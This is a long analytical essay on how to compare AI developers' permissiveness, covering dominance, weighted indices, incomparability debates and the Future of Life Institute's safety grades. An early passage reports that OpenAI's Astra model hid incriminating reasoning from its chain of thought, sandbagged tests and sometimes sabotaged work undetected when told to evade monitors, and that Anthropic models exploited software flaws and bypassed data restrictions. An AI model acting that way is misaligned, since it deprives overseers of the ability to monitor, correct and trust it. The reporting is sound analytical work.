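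Sixteen days after announcing the pause, OpenAI released Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level. The training run was OpenAI's largest so far and used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Approved organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got the model first. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to get it within days, but OpenAI limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

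OpenAI had completed its largest training run ever at about the same time that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Its position on training compute is hard to classify because the release suggests aggression while the postponed run suggests caution.

The safety evidence on Astra was also mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI released Astra anyway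 and relied more on monitoring, extending it to all external use of the model with tools, even though its models were becoming better at evading monitors.

Anthropic made no similar pause. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If that were true, the lack of a pause would not make Anthropic less cautious, because it would have had less to fix.

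The claim looks weaker given the report Anthropic published two months later on unintended actions by its models in testing and internal use. The report included cases of models exploiting software flaws and bypassing data restrictions, as Patience (2026) described in *Patience on AI*. In February, Anthropic had also softened its commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

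### Meta keeps one model closed and gives another away

In April 2026 Meta looked like one of the more restrictive developers. It withheld the weights of its new Muse Spark model and offered API access only as a private preview for selected partners. Fortune (2026) called this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

Four months later the company changed direction. It released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He also presented open models as a way to compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot.

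But Meta kept its best model closed. On 12 October it released Muse Wonder, which Patience considers Meta's first model at the level of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, but did not publish the weights. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Meta calls the most capable open-weight model from the United States.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. The model runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. Meta's earlier Llama 3.1 405B has about half as many parameters but needed at least eight H100 chips. An open release of this size therefore now reaches more people than its parameter count suggests.

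Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public, and tested it for the most severe risks. The model met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework, but anyone who downloads the weights can undo the additional safety training. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer when the US government objected to it, but if Meta withdrew Muse Spark Open from its own sites, copies would remain on other people's computers.

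Meta released Muse Spark Open far more broadly than Muse Wonder, but its reasons are unclear. It may have thought Muse Wonder too dangerous to publish. It may also have wanted to sell access to its best model, although Patience doubts that it is well placed to do so, because it has no cloud business or enterprise sales force. Meta says it opened Muse Spark because it wants "everyone to have access to the best models", which does not fit well with keeping its best one closed.

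### A profile belongs to a model and a date

Meta's two October releases show why a company does not always have one profile. Its frontier model was closed, and its open-weight model was weaker. Combining Meta's most permissive position on each dimension would describe a developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model, and no Meta model fits that description. Describing only Meta's strongest model would leave out the open-weight release, which nobody can reverse.

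A comparison of developers therefore needs a rule for choosing which model to compare. The strongest model is a sensible choice if the worry is abilities that no one has dealt with before. The most widely released model may matter more if the worry is that a developer cannot withdraw a model after discovering a problem. Some factors, such as total computing power and what the developer hopes to build, apply to the whole company. For example, OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher did not depend on which version of Astra it was selling.

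A comparison also needs a date. Anthropic's strongest generally available model was open to everyone on 9 June, to no one by the end of 12 June and to everyone again by 1 July. Judging by its announcements, Anthropic kept models of this class for a few dozen organisations in April but sold them to the public with safeguards in November.

Which developer ranks higher can depend on the date. In April, Meta offered outside developers less access to Muse Spark than its rivals offered to their paid models. By mid-October, Meta was the only one of the four largest US developers in the table with a leading open-weight release that year. Averaging these two positions for 2026 would be misleading, because Meta never held the average position.

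### A constraint is not caution

The June shutdown was Anthropic's most restrictive position on Fable 5 all year, but it doesn't show caution, because the company had no legal way to keep serving all its customers. Anthropic had released the model to everyone three days earlier, and restored it soon after the government relaxed its controls. A restriction is better evidence of caution when the developer could have lifted it, as in April, when Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview and chose not to.

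OpenAI's pause was a form of caution, though a less obvious one because, as Forlini reports, the company's own framework had committed it to pause development at the Critical level. But OpenAI wrote that framework and could have changed it, as Anthropic had done with its commitment in February.

Since launching Mythos 5, Anthropic has expanded access to it in consultation with the US government. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the remaining restriction reflects the company's judgment and how much the government's.

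The same problem affects the compute column. Epoch AI describes the leading Chinese laboratories as competitive in capabilities but with fewer resources than the largest US developers. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research compute in 2024 as Z.ai did in the year to mid-2025. At least part of that gap probably reflects limited access to chips rather than caution about large training runs, because US export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Z.ai is also a much smaller company, so having less money is another likely reason.

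Z.ai still counts as less permissive than OpenAI on training compute. But its smaller runs are weak evidence about its risk tolerance, meaning how much expected harm it would accept for a given benefit. Its spending under the present chip restrictions does not settle whether it would train on the same scale as OpenAI if chips became cheap and plentiful in China.

Business decisions can have the same effect. SpaceXAI used the least computing power of the five US developers at the end of 2025. Its parent, SpaceX, has since built data centres rapidly, but rents some of the capacity to other companies, including SpaceXAI's rivals Anthropic and Google. SpaceXAI might have used that capacity to train its own models, so a low figure for its computing power does not mean that it is trying to slow down.

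A shortage of chips might make a developer more permissive about releasing weights, since a company that publishes them doesn't have to run the model for every user. This may be one reason Moonshot and DeepSeek release open weights, though they could also be trying to win users abroad or attract researchers. If the shortage is a reason, it makes them look cautious on compute and aggressive on release, whatever they believe about the risks.

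## When one developer is more permissive than another

One developer is clearly more permissive than another when it is at least as permissive on every dimension and more permissive on at least one. Its profile then dominates the other's. Two profiles are incomparable if each is more permissive than the other on some dimension. A profile is undominated if no other profile dominates it. Dominance is a standard concept in research on decisions with several goals, such as buying a car that is both good and cheap. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) defines it formally.

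Here is an invented example with three developers and two dimensions:

| Developer | Largest training run (operations) | Who can get the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^27 | Paying customers |
| B | 10^25 | Anyone, as open weights |
| C | 10^26 | A few dozen approved organisations |

A is more permissive than C on both measures, because it trains larger models and releases them more widely. B can't be ranked against either, because it has the smallest training run but the widest release. So no developer is more permissive than A or B on both measures.

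No developer in the table is more permissive than A or B. But neither of them is more permissive than the other, so no developer in the table is more permissive than all the rest. People who speak of "the most permissive developer" usually seem to mean one that is more permissive than all the rest, although they may have evidence only that no other developer is more permissive than it.

The weaker claim, that no other developer dominates this one, is always true of at least one developer. A search for one can start with any developer in the group and keep moving to a developer that dominates the current one. Each move leads to a more permissive profile, so the search never returns to an earlier developer, and because the group is finite, it must end at one that nobody dominates. If there are no ties and only one developer is undominated, every search ends there and that developer is more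 permissive than all the others, but if two or more are undominated, no developer is more permissive than all the others.

Dominance is one of several possible rules. Muñoz (2024), in *12 Open Questions about Multidimensional Value*, represents the value of a thing as a list of numbers, one for each dimension. Coffee might get (10, 5) and tea (5, 10). Dominance doesn't rank these two, while adding up the numbers makes them equal. A lexical rule compares things on the most important dimension first and uses the others only to break ties, so it ranks coffee higher if the first dimension is more important. Dominance has the advantage that people can agree on its rankings without agreeing on which dimension matters more.

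### What dominance requires of the dimensions

A developer dominates another only if it is at least as permissive on every dimension. This is stricter than requiring that it not be less permissive on any dimension, because some access tiers can't be ranked against each other. Turning off nearly all safeguards for 40 organisations, for example, is neither more nor less permissive than turning off a few for thousands of people, and the two are not equally permissive either. For training compute the two conditions are the same, because any two figures are either equal or one is higher.

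Hedden and Muñoz (2024), in *Dimensions of value*, show that the looser condition leads to a contradiction. Their example, which builds on one by the philosopher Caspar Hare, concerns the welfare of three people, but it also works for the access tiers of three developers if each field of risk counts separately:

| Developer | Cybersecurity | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A few safeguards off for thousands | Nearly all off for 40 organisations | Nearly all off for 50 organisations |
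| Q | Nearly all off for 50 organisations | A few safeguards off for thousands | Nearly all off for 40 organisations |
| R | Nearly all off for 40 organisations | Nearly all off for 50 organisations | A few safeguards off for thousands |

P's policy is more permissive than Q's in chemistry, and in the other two fields neither policy is less permissive than the other. Under the looser condition, P is therefore more permissive than Q. By the same reasoning, Q is more permissive than R because of cybersecurity, and R is more permissive than P because of biology, so the ranking is circular. The stricter condition avoids this because it leaves all three incomparable.

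OpenAI probably used more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025. If the two companies matched on everything except computing power and access tiers, OpenAI would dominate Anthropic only if its tiers were at least as permissive as Anthropic's.

Some philosophers doubt that an option that dominates another must rank above it overall. Ruth Chang argues that a life with more pleasure, and just as much of everything else, may be worse because it is unbalanced. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if balance matters in itself, it is another dimension. In their example, one life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 and 50. If the score for balance is minus twice the gap between those two scores, the first life gets 0 and the second gets −100, so the second no longer dominates the first.

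The same reply applies to training compute. If two developers differ only in that one spends extra compute on testing its models for dangerous behaviour, it would be odd to call that one more permissive. By Hedden and Muñoz's reasoning, this suggests that compute spent on making models more capable is a better dimension than total compute.

Hedden and Muñoz reject the objection that some differences are too small to count. They think two mildly insightful extra lines would make a novel better overall if they made it more insightful and changed nothing else. Likewise, a developer that trains with 1% more compute than an otherwise identical rival is slightly more permissive. In practice, outsiders couldn't establish this, because estimates of computing power are uncertain by far more than 1%.

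### How quickly the ranking fails

Suppose a developer's position on one dimension gives no information about its position on any other, and no two developers tie. On each dimension, a given developer then has an even chance of being more permissive than a given rival. The chance that it is more permissive on all D dimensions is 1/2^D, and the rival has the same chance. The probability that the two are comparable is therefore

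2/2^D.

With five dimensions this is 2/32, or 6.25%. How the positions are spread along each scale does not matter, because only their order counts (Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues, 2026, *From Gaussian to stable and back*).

The chance that one developer is more permissive than everyone is also easy to work out. Some developer comes first on the first dimension. In a group of N, it has a 1/N chance of coming first on each of the other D − 1 dimensions, so the probability that one developer tops them all is

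N^(1−D).

For five developers and five dimensions, this is 1 in 625.

The average number of undominated developers takes a little more work. Call it A(n, d) for n developers and d dimensions. With one dimension only the top developer is undominated, so A(n, 1) = 1. With more dimensions, line the developers up by their position on the last one, from most to least permissive. Only the developers ahead of the one in place k can dominate it, since it beats everyone behind it on the last dimension. Those ahead already beat it on the last dimension, so one of them dominates it if it also beats it on all the rest. The developer in place k is therefore undominated exactly when it is undominated among the first k developers on the other d − 1 dimensions. On average A(k, d−1) of those k developers are undominated, and each is equally likely to be one of them, so its chance is A(k, d−1)/k. Adding up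 the chances for every place gives

A(n, d) = A(1, d−1)/1 + A(2, d−1)/2 + … + A(n, d−1)/n.

For five developers and two dimensions, the chances are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which add up to 2.28. For three dimensions they are 1, 0.75, 0.61, 0.52 and 0.46, which add up to 3.34. The table shows all three results for up to five dimensions.

| Dimensions | Chance that two developers are comparable | Chance that one of five tops every dimension | Average number undominated out of five |
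|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 2.28 |
| 3 | 25% | 4% | 3.34 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 4.05 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 0.16% | 4.48 |

*On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors* (Bentley, Kung and colleagues, 1978) is a well-known source for this average. Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel had already studied the same quantity in *On the distribution of the number of admissible points* (1966), and Bhattacharjee and colleagues trace the subject to them.

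A complete ranking is much less likely still. Dominance ranks all five developers only if every dimension puts them in the same order. Five developers can be ordered in 120 ways, so the chance is 1 in 120 with two dimensions and about 1 in 207 million with five.

Adding developers makes it even less likely that one will rank first on every dimension, although a larger share of them are dominated. With 100 developers and five dimensions, about 44% would be undominated on average, compared with nearly 90% in a group of five. The chance that any of the 100 would rank first on all five dimensions is 1 in 100 million.

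Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, worked out how many dimensions it takes for dominance to almost disappear. For a large group of n members, the threshold is about 2.885 times the natural logarithm of n. Near that threshold, only about one member is dominated on average, and well above it, probably none are. The formula is for large groups, but it gives a reasonable estimate of 4.6 dimensions for five developers. The exact average number of dominated developers is 0.95 with four dimensions and 0.52 with five.

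Allmendinger and colleagues observed the same effect in computer experiments. They generated artificial problems with ten yes-or-no choices, which allow 1,024 solutions, and scored each solution on between 2 and 20 goals. Fewer than 5% of solutions were undominated with two goals, about half with seven and more than 99% with twenty. Ilienko and Jin's threshold for 1,024 solutions is almost exactly twenty goals.

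### When the dimensions are related

The 6.25% figure assumes that a developer's positions on different dimensions are independent, but real positions are not. More pairs are comparable if developers that are permissive on one dimension tend to be permissive on the others, and fewer are if they tend to be cautious on another.

With two dimensions, the size of the effect has a simple formula if positions on both follow bell curves. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives the formula for Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that the two dimensions put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. For a correlation of ρ it equals (2/π) arcsin ρ. The chance that two developers are comparable is therefore 1/2 + (arcsin ρ)/π:

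| Correlation between the two dimensions | Chance that two developers are comparable |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 33% |
| −0.9 | 14% |

Positive correlation makes more pairs of developers comparable, especially when there are many dimensions. Suppose there are five dimensions and every two have a correlation of 0.5. The gap between two developers on each dimension then behaves like a random number for that dimension minus another random number that all five dimensions share. The gaps all have the same sign if the shared number is the highest or lowest of the six, which happens a third of the time. So a third of pairs are comparable, about five times as many as under independence, and the other two-thirds have no order.

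Negative correlation would arise if developers used caution on one dimension to justify permissiveness on another. Anthropic did something like this when it released Fable 5 to everyone but gave it broad filters against misuse. *Skyline Operator on Anti-correlated Distributions* (Shang and Kitsuregawa, 2013) studies this kind of trade-off in database searches, for example when hotels near the beach tend to be expensive. Applied to developers, its model limits total permissiveness. A developer's position on each dimension is a number from 0 (most cautious) to 1 (most permissive), and its positions can add up to at most 1, so a developer that is fully permissive on one dimension must be as cautious as possible on the rest.

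If profiles are spread evenly within that limit, their formula gives an average of 3.06 undominated developers out of five for two dimensions, 4.28 for three and 4.93 for five. Under independence, the averages were 2.28, 3.34 and 4.48. If every developer used its whole allowance, all five would always be undominated, because each could go further on one dimension only by holding back on another.

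The correlation between two goals can greatly affect how many solutions are undominated. For artificial problems with two goals, *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) counts the solutions that no slightly altered version dominates. In one set of problems, the average count fell from 82,093 when the correlation was −0.9 to 672 when it was 0.9. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) reports that the number of solutions that no other solution dominates also falls as the correlation rises.

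AI developers probably show both kinds of correlation. Compute and capability target tend to go together, and so do release breadth, autonomy and access tiers when a developer publishes its weights. But developers that are more permissive on the first group of dimensions may well be less permissive on the second. In late 2026, the US companies with the most computing power kept their strongest models closed, while Moonshot and DeepSeek, which probably had less, published weights. Seven developers are too few to estimate a correlation with any confidence.

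If the dimensions in each group moved together perfectly, the five would act like two. Half of all pairs of developers would then be comparable if the two groups were unrelated, and a third would be if the correlation between the groups were −0.5. Both shares are much higher than 6.25%, but at least half of the pairs still couldn't be ranked.

Developers can also be comparable when they tie on some dimensions, though the calculation excludes ties. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Moonshot's K3 both have open weights, so the two companies are roughly level on release breadth, autonomy and access tiers for these models. Meta probably has more computing power. If its capability target is also at least as ambitious as Moonshot's, its profile for Muse Spark Open dominates Moonshot's for K3. Meta's profile for Muse Wonder does not dominate Moonshot's for K3, because Meta kept Muse Wonder's weights closed.

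### Level, vague or unranked

One developer may be more permissive overall even when neither profile dominates the other. Suppose B's downloadable model in the first example were so weak that it could barely write a sentence. Most people would then call A more permissive, even though B releases more widely. In harder cases, neither developer seems more permissive overall, even to someone who has considered every dimension.

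Philosophers have long debated such cases, though mostly about what is better rather than what is more permissive. The two comparisons have a similar structure. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel call a concept multidimensional if how much it applies to something depends on several of that thing's features. One example is "democratic", which depends on elections, voter turnout, civil liberties and more. "Permissive" also fits this definition.

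The usual objection to calling the two developers in a hard case equally permissive is the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) illustrates it with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. Similarly, if A and B were equally permissive, training with 1% more compute would make A more permissive than B, and it is hard to believe that so small a change would decide their ranking.

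The invented table gives a shorter argument against treating all incomparable profiles as level. B is incomparable with both A and C. If that made B level with each of them, A and C would be level with each other, but A dominates C.

Another suggestion is that "more permissive" is vague, as "bald" is. John Broome asks us to hold one option fixed and line up versions of the other from worst to best. For developers, we would keep B as it is and imagine versions of A with more and more compute. B is more permissive at one end and A is at the other, with a zone in between where neither seems to be. Broome argues that if this zone contains more than one version of A, it is neither true nor false of those versions that A is more permissive than B.

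His argument depends on the principle that if it is false that B is more permissive than A, but not false that A is more permissive than B, then it is true that A is more permissive than B. Critics have proposed many counterexamples. A simpler defence of the vagueness view is that everyone already accepts that words like "good" are vague, so if vagueness can explain the hard cases, we don't need a more mysterious explanation.

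Raz thinks instead that some options are unranked, meaning it is plainly false that either is better or that they are equal. Others reject this but look for a fourth way two things can compare, besides better, worse and equal. Derek Parfit imagined a prize jury comparing a novelist with two poets, one of whom is slightly better than the other. The novelist may be neither better nor worse than either poet, and Parfit would call the novelist roughly equal to each.

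In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) argued that things with value are never incomparable and that there are more ways of comparing them than people usually suppose. In later work, she says that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par" in creativity. Her argument starts with a sculptor clearly less creative than Mozart and improves him in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. She argues that a small step in one respect cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. However, this resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, and that reasoning fails if repeated often enough. *On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) argues that two things can be on a par only if they differ on several dimensions, as developers do.

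Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl argue that nothing is incomparable in value. Some of their arguments rest on the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to those arguments. The matching principle for developers is that if one is permissive and another is not, the first is more permissive. This seems almost undeniable, but it means that anyone who calls Meta permissive and OpenAI not permissive would have to rank Meta as more permissive, even though OpenAI uses more computing power.

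Vagueness is probably the best explanation of most hard cases about permissiveness. People use the word "permissive" without having agreed how much compute counts for as much as a wider release, so it would be surprising if its meaning settled every comparison. On one common account of vagueness, a claim is true if it is true on every way of making the vague word precise. Suppose every precise meaning of "permissive" ranks some developer first, but different meanings rank different developers first. Then it is true that some developer is the most permissive, but not true of any particular developer. If the top developers are truly unranked or on a par, it is false even that some developer is the most permissive.

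These views also leave open whether the developers' positions alone settle the comparison. Hedden and Muñoz recommend the working assumption that they do, which they call Dimensionalism. They discuss a possible counterexample in which simplicity matters more for theories in physics than in ecology, so that how good a theory is overall depends on its field as well as on its simplicity and its fit with the data. Similarly, release breadth might matter more to someone worried about criminals using a model, and training compute more to someone worried about a model escaping from its developer. Hedden and Muñoz would look for deeper dimensions that explain the difference, such as how much of each kind of danger a developer allows. Until someone finds them, two people could agree on every position in the table of developers and still disagree about who is more permissive.

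## Whether one score can settle the ranking

Dominance leaves many pairs of developers unranked because it never trades one dimension off against another. Someone who wants an overall ranking could reply that people often make such trade-offs. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, ranks countries by a single number that combines health, education and income. A researcher could likewise score AI developers on the five dimensions and add up the scores. The researcher could also rank developers by how much risk each one creates, which would give a reason for counting some dimensions more than others.

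### Adding up and multiplying

In an invented example, three developers are scored from 1 (most cautious) to 10 (most permissive) on two dimensions, the size of the model they train and how widely they share it. X trains a very large model and shares it with almost nobody, Y trains a small one that anyone can download, and Z is in between on both.

| Developer | Training compute | Release breadth | Sum | Product |
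|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

None of the three dominates another. Adding the scores puts Z last, and multiplying them puts Z first.

The sum above counts both dimensions equally, but no other weighting puts Z first either. If compute counts for w and release breadth for 1 − w, X scores 1 + 8w, Y scores 9 − 8w and Z always scores 4. The scores of X and Y add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more, which is higher than Z's score.

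*ParetoChat* (2026) calls an option like Z "unsupported", the standard term in research on decisions with several goals for an option that nothing dominates but no weighted sum can put first. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to pick extreme options, and that some other formulas do so less.

Whether Z should come first depends on the danger. Criminals can misuse a model only if it is capable enough to help them and they can get hold of it. Multiplying the scores for capability and release breadth suits this danger, because a very low score on either keeps the product low. But if the danger is that a model escapes from its developer's own computers, release breadth matters much less and X is the most worrying.

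Multiplying scores also requires scales with a true zero. If 10 is added to every score, so that the scales run from 11 to 20, the products become 209 for X and Y and 196 for Z. Z is now last, although nothing about the developers has changed. Training compute has a true zero, but the six levels of release breadth could just as well be numbered from 11 as from 1.

Adding scores makes the ranking depend on the size of the gaps between them. A training run of 10^27 operations is 100 times as large as one of 10^25, but only two steps higher on a scale that counts zeros. With the raw number of operations as the score, compute would probably outweigh every other dimension. Multiplying scores gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, so the choice between a sum and a product is partly a choice of scale. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) mentions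 that the United Nations' Human Development Index switched in 2010 from an ordinary average to a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores.

An equally weighted score depends on how finely someone has divided the subject. If a developer lets anyone download a model, that one decision largely determines its scores for release breadth, autonomy and access tiers, which together make up 60% of the total weight. Suppose an open developer scores 10 on each of these three dimensions and 2 on both compute and capability target, while a closed developer scores 4 on each of the three and 10 on the other two. The open developer ranks as more permissive, by 34 to 32. If the three dimensions count as one, the closed developer ranks as more permissive, by 24 to 14.

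### How many rankings survive a change of weights

In an earlier version of the same paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) measured how much the choice of weights matters in well-known indices. For each pair of countries, they checked whether the one with the higher score would stay ahead under every possible set of weights. They proved that this happens exactly when the higher-scoring country dominates the other.

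If one country is at least as good as another on every dimension, no choice of weights can rank it lower. If it is worse on even one dimension, putting all the weight on that dimension ranks it lower. Anyone who uses a weighted sum without committing to weights therefore gets only the rankings that dominance already gave.

The table shows how many pairs of countries kept their order under all weights. The last column gives the share expected for unrelated dimensions, 2/2^D.

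| Index | Dimensions | Pairs that keep their order | Prediction if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index (2004 data) | 3 | 69.8% | 25% |
| Environmental Performance Index, in two parts | 2 | 47.4% | 50% |
| The same index, in six parts | 6 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| The same index, in ten parts | 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Index of Economic Freedom | 10 | 6.5% | 0.2% |

The Human Development Index gives a fairly robust ranking because countries that score high on one of its dimensions usually score high on the others. The three versions of the environmental index use the same data, but the versions with fewer parts average several variables together. Merging variables makes a ranking look more robust because it hides the disagreements between them. Merging the five dimensions of permissiveness into two would produce more comparable pairs of developers for the same reason.

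Even in the Human Development Index, the order of countries with similar scores often depends on how the components are weighted. Among the top ten countries, only four of the 45 pairs keep their order under all weights. Norway came first in 2004 and Iceland second, but Iceland had the better health score, so enough weight on health would reverse them. This is discouraging for a ranking of AI developers, since people are most likely to argue about developers with similar scores.

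Limits on the weights would help, if people could agree on them. Seth and McGillivray developed a test that assumes people agree on the minimum and maximum weight of each dimension. Suppose everyone agreed that each of the five dimensions should count for at least 10%, which would limit each to at most 60%. By the method of Foster and colleagues, one developer would then rank at least as high as another under all permitted weights exactly when its average lead across the five dimensions was at least as large as its biggest shortfall on any one.

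For example, a developer might be 4 points more permissive than a rival on four dimensions and 2 points less permissive on the fifth. Its average lead is 2.8, so it ranks as more permissive under all permitted weights, although it does not dominate the rival. If the gap on the fifth dimension were 3 points, the average lead would be 2.6 and the order would depend on the weights.

Limiting the weights in this way can make a big difference. When Foster and colleagues kept each weight in the Human Development Index between 25% and 50%, about 92% of all pairs of countries kept their order whichever weights in that range were used. But this method works only if the size of the difference between two scores is meaningful. Dominance requires only a ranking on each dimension, which is about all anyone has for capability target and autonomy.

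### Ranking by risk

One way to choose the weights is by risk. If a developer's risk is the harm it can be expected to cause, then each dimension, such as release breadth, should count for as much as it adds to that harm. All five dimensions then have a common scale.

Suppose that, for the three invented developers, the risk of misuse is proportional to compute times release breadth, and the risk of a model escaping is proportional to compute alone. The table gives each developer's total risk with the two risks weighted equally, and with escape risk weighted double.

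| Developer | Misuse | Escape | Total, counted equally | Total, escape counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Z | 16 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

Z creates the most risk in the first case and X in the second. Two people could agree on every score and both formulas and still disagree about which developer is riskiest, because they differ on how bad an escape would be.

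However, they would agree that X creates more risk than Y as long as they give escape any weight, although neither dominates the other. Ranking by risk can therefore settle some comparisons that dominance leaves open, even among people who disagree about how serious each danger is. They must still agree on what causes each danger.

AI developers have no such shared account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' published policies on catastrophic risk. It found that no company published the probability or severity scores it would need to prioritise its risks, and that every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

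The companies also monitor different dangers. Most monitor between two and four kinds. Only Google DeepMind covered all four that the researchers looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI that automates AI research. OpenAI divided the risks of autonomous AI into several categories, including models that copy themselves. The Canadian company Cohere left such risks out because it considered research on them not yet mature. A ranking based on Cohere's list would give little weight to autonomy, while one based on OpenAI's might give it a lot.

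Release breadth poses a deeper problem because people disagree about whether a wider release increases risk at all. Keeping a model closed makes misuse harder, but it may also concentrate power in a few companies, a concern Meta's chief executive gave as one reason for opening models. If concentrated power is dangerous enough, a wider release could reduce total risk. A developer that is more permissive than another on every dimension might then create less risk.

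In that case, a ranking by risk would measure something that may matter more than permissiveness, but it could not show which developer is the most permissive.

The risk a developer creates also depends on what its rivals have done. Stelling and colleagues report that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors. On that measure, the first company to publish a model that can write dangerous cyberattacks adds a lot of risk, and a second company that publishes an equally capable model a week later adds much less. The two companies are still equally permissive on release breadth, because both published their models.

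### An index that ranks most companies

The best evidence that AI companies can be ranked comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded the safety practices of nine companies, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The index has 37 indicators in six domains:

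| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
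| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

Nine companies form 36 pairs. In 31 of them, or 86%, one company's grades dominate the other's across all six domains. If grades in the six domains were unrelated, this would be true of only about 3% of pairs.

Mistral, a French company, is last or joint last in every domain, and every other company beats it in at least one. On these grades, no choice of weights could lift Mistral above another company, so it is reasonable to call its safety practices the weakest in the index. This result counts against the view that AI companies differ on too many dimensions for such a claim.

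All five exceptions involve the current harms domain, which covers safety benchmarks, real incidents and some company policies. Meta has worse grades there than Z.ai and Alibaba, but better grades in four other domains. xAI has worse grades there than Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, partly because people used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors. xAI has better grades than all three on risk assessment and safety frameworks.

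Some disagreements between domains show up only in the numerical scores. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ for risk assessment, but OpenAI's numerical score is higher, so neither company dominates the other. Alibaba's letter grades are at least as good as Z.ai's in every domain, yet Z.ai has a slightly higher overall score. Since the overall score is the average of the domain scores, Z.ai must be ahead in some domain where the two have the same letter. At most 29 pairs are therefore comparable by numerical scores.

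Other ties in letter grades may conceal more reversals. One company has a better letter grade than the other in all six domains in only 18 pairs, each of which compares Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind with one of the other six companies. The gap between those two groups is clear, but the order within each is less certain.

### Why the index does not settle permissiveness

The grades may agree across domains partly because the same panel gave all of them. Not every reviewer graded every domain, but a reviewer with a good general impression of a company might still have graded it generously in several.

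A company's openness may also affect its score. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. The four companies with the lowest overall scores, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not return its survey. They may well have weaker practices than the others, but the panel also had less evidence of anything they did well.

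If the domains agree because they partly measure the same thing, six good grades amount to fewer than six separate pieces of evidence. Foster and colleagues raise this concern about the Human Development Index, whose rankings are robust because its components largely repeat one another. In the *AI Safety Index*, the grades for safety frameworks alone give almost the same order as the overall scores, with only xAI out of place apart from ties.

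More importantly, the index covers only safety practices. It does not measure how much compute a company trains with, how widely it releases its models or how much autonomy it gives them. A company can test its models carefully and publish detailed policies while training the largest models in the world.

The four companies with the best scores in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are also the four that its conclusion describes as "racing hardest toward the capability frontier". Mistral, which has the worst score, is not among them.

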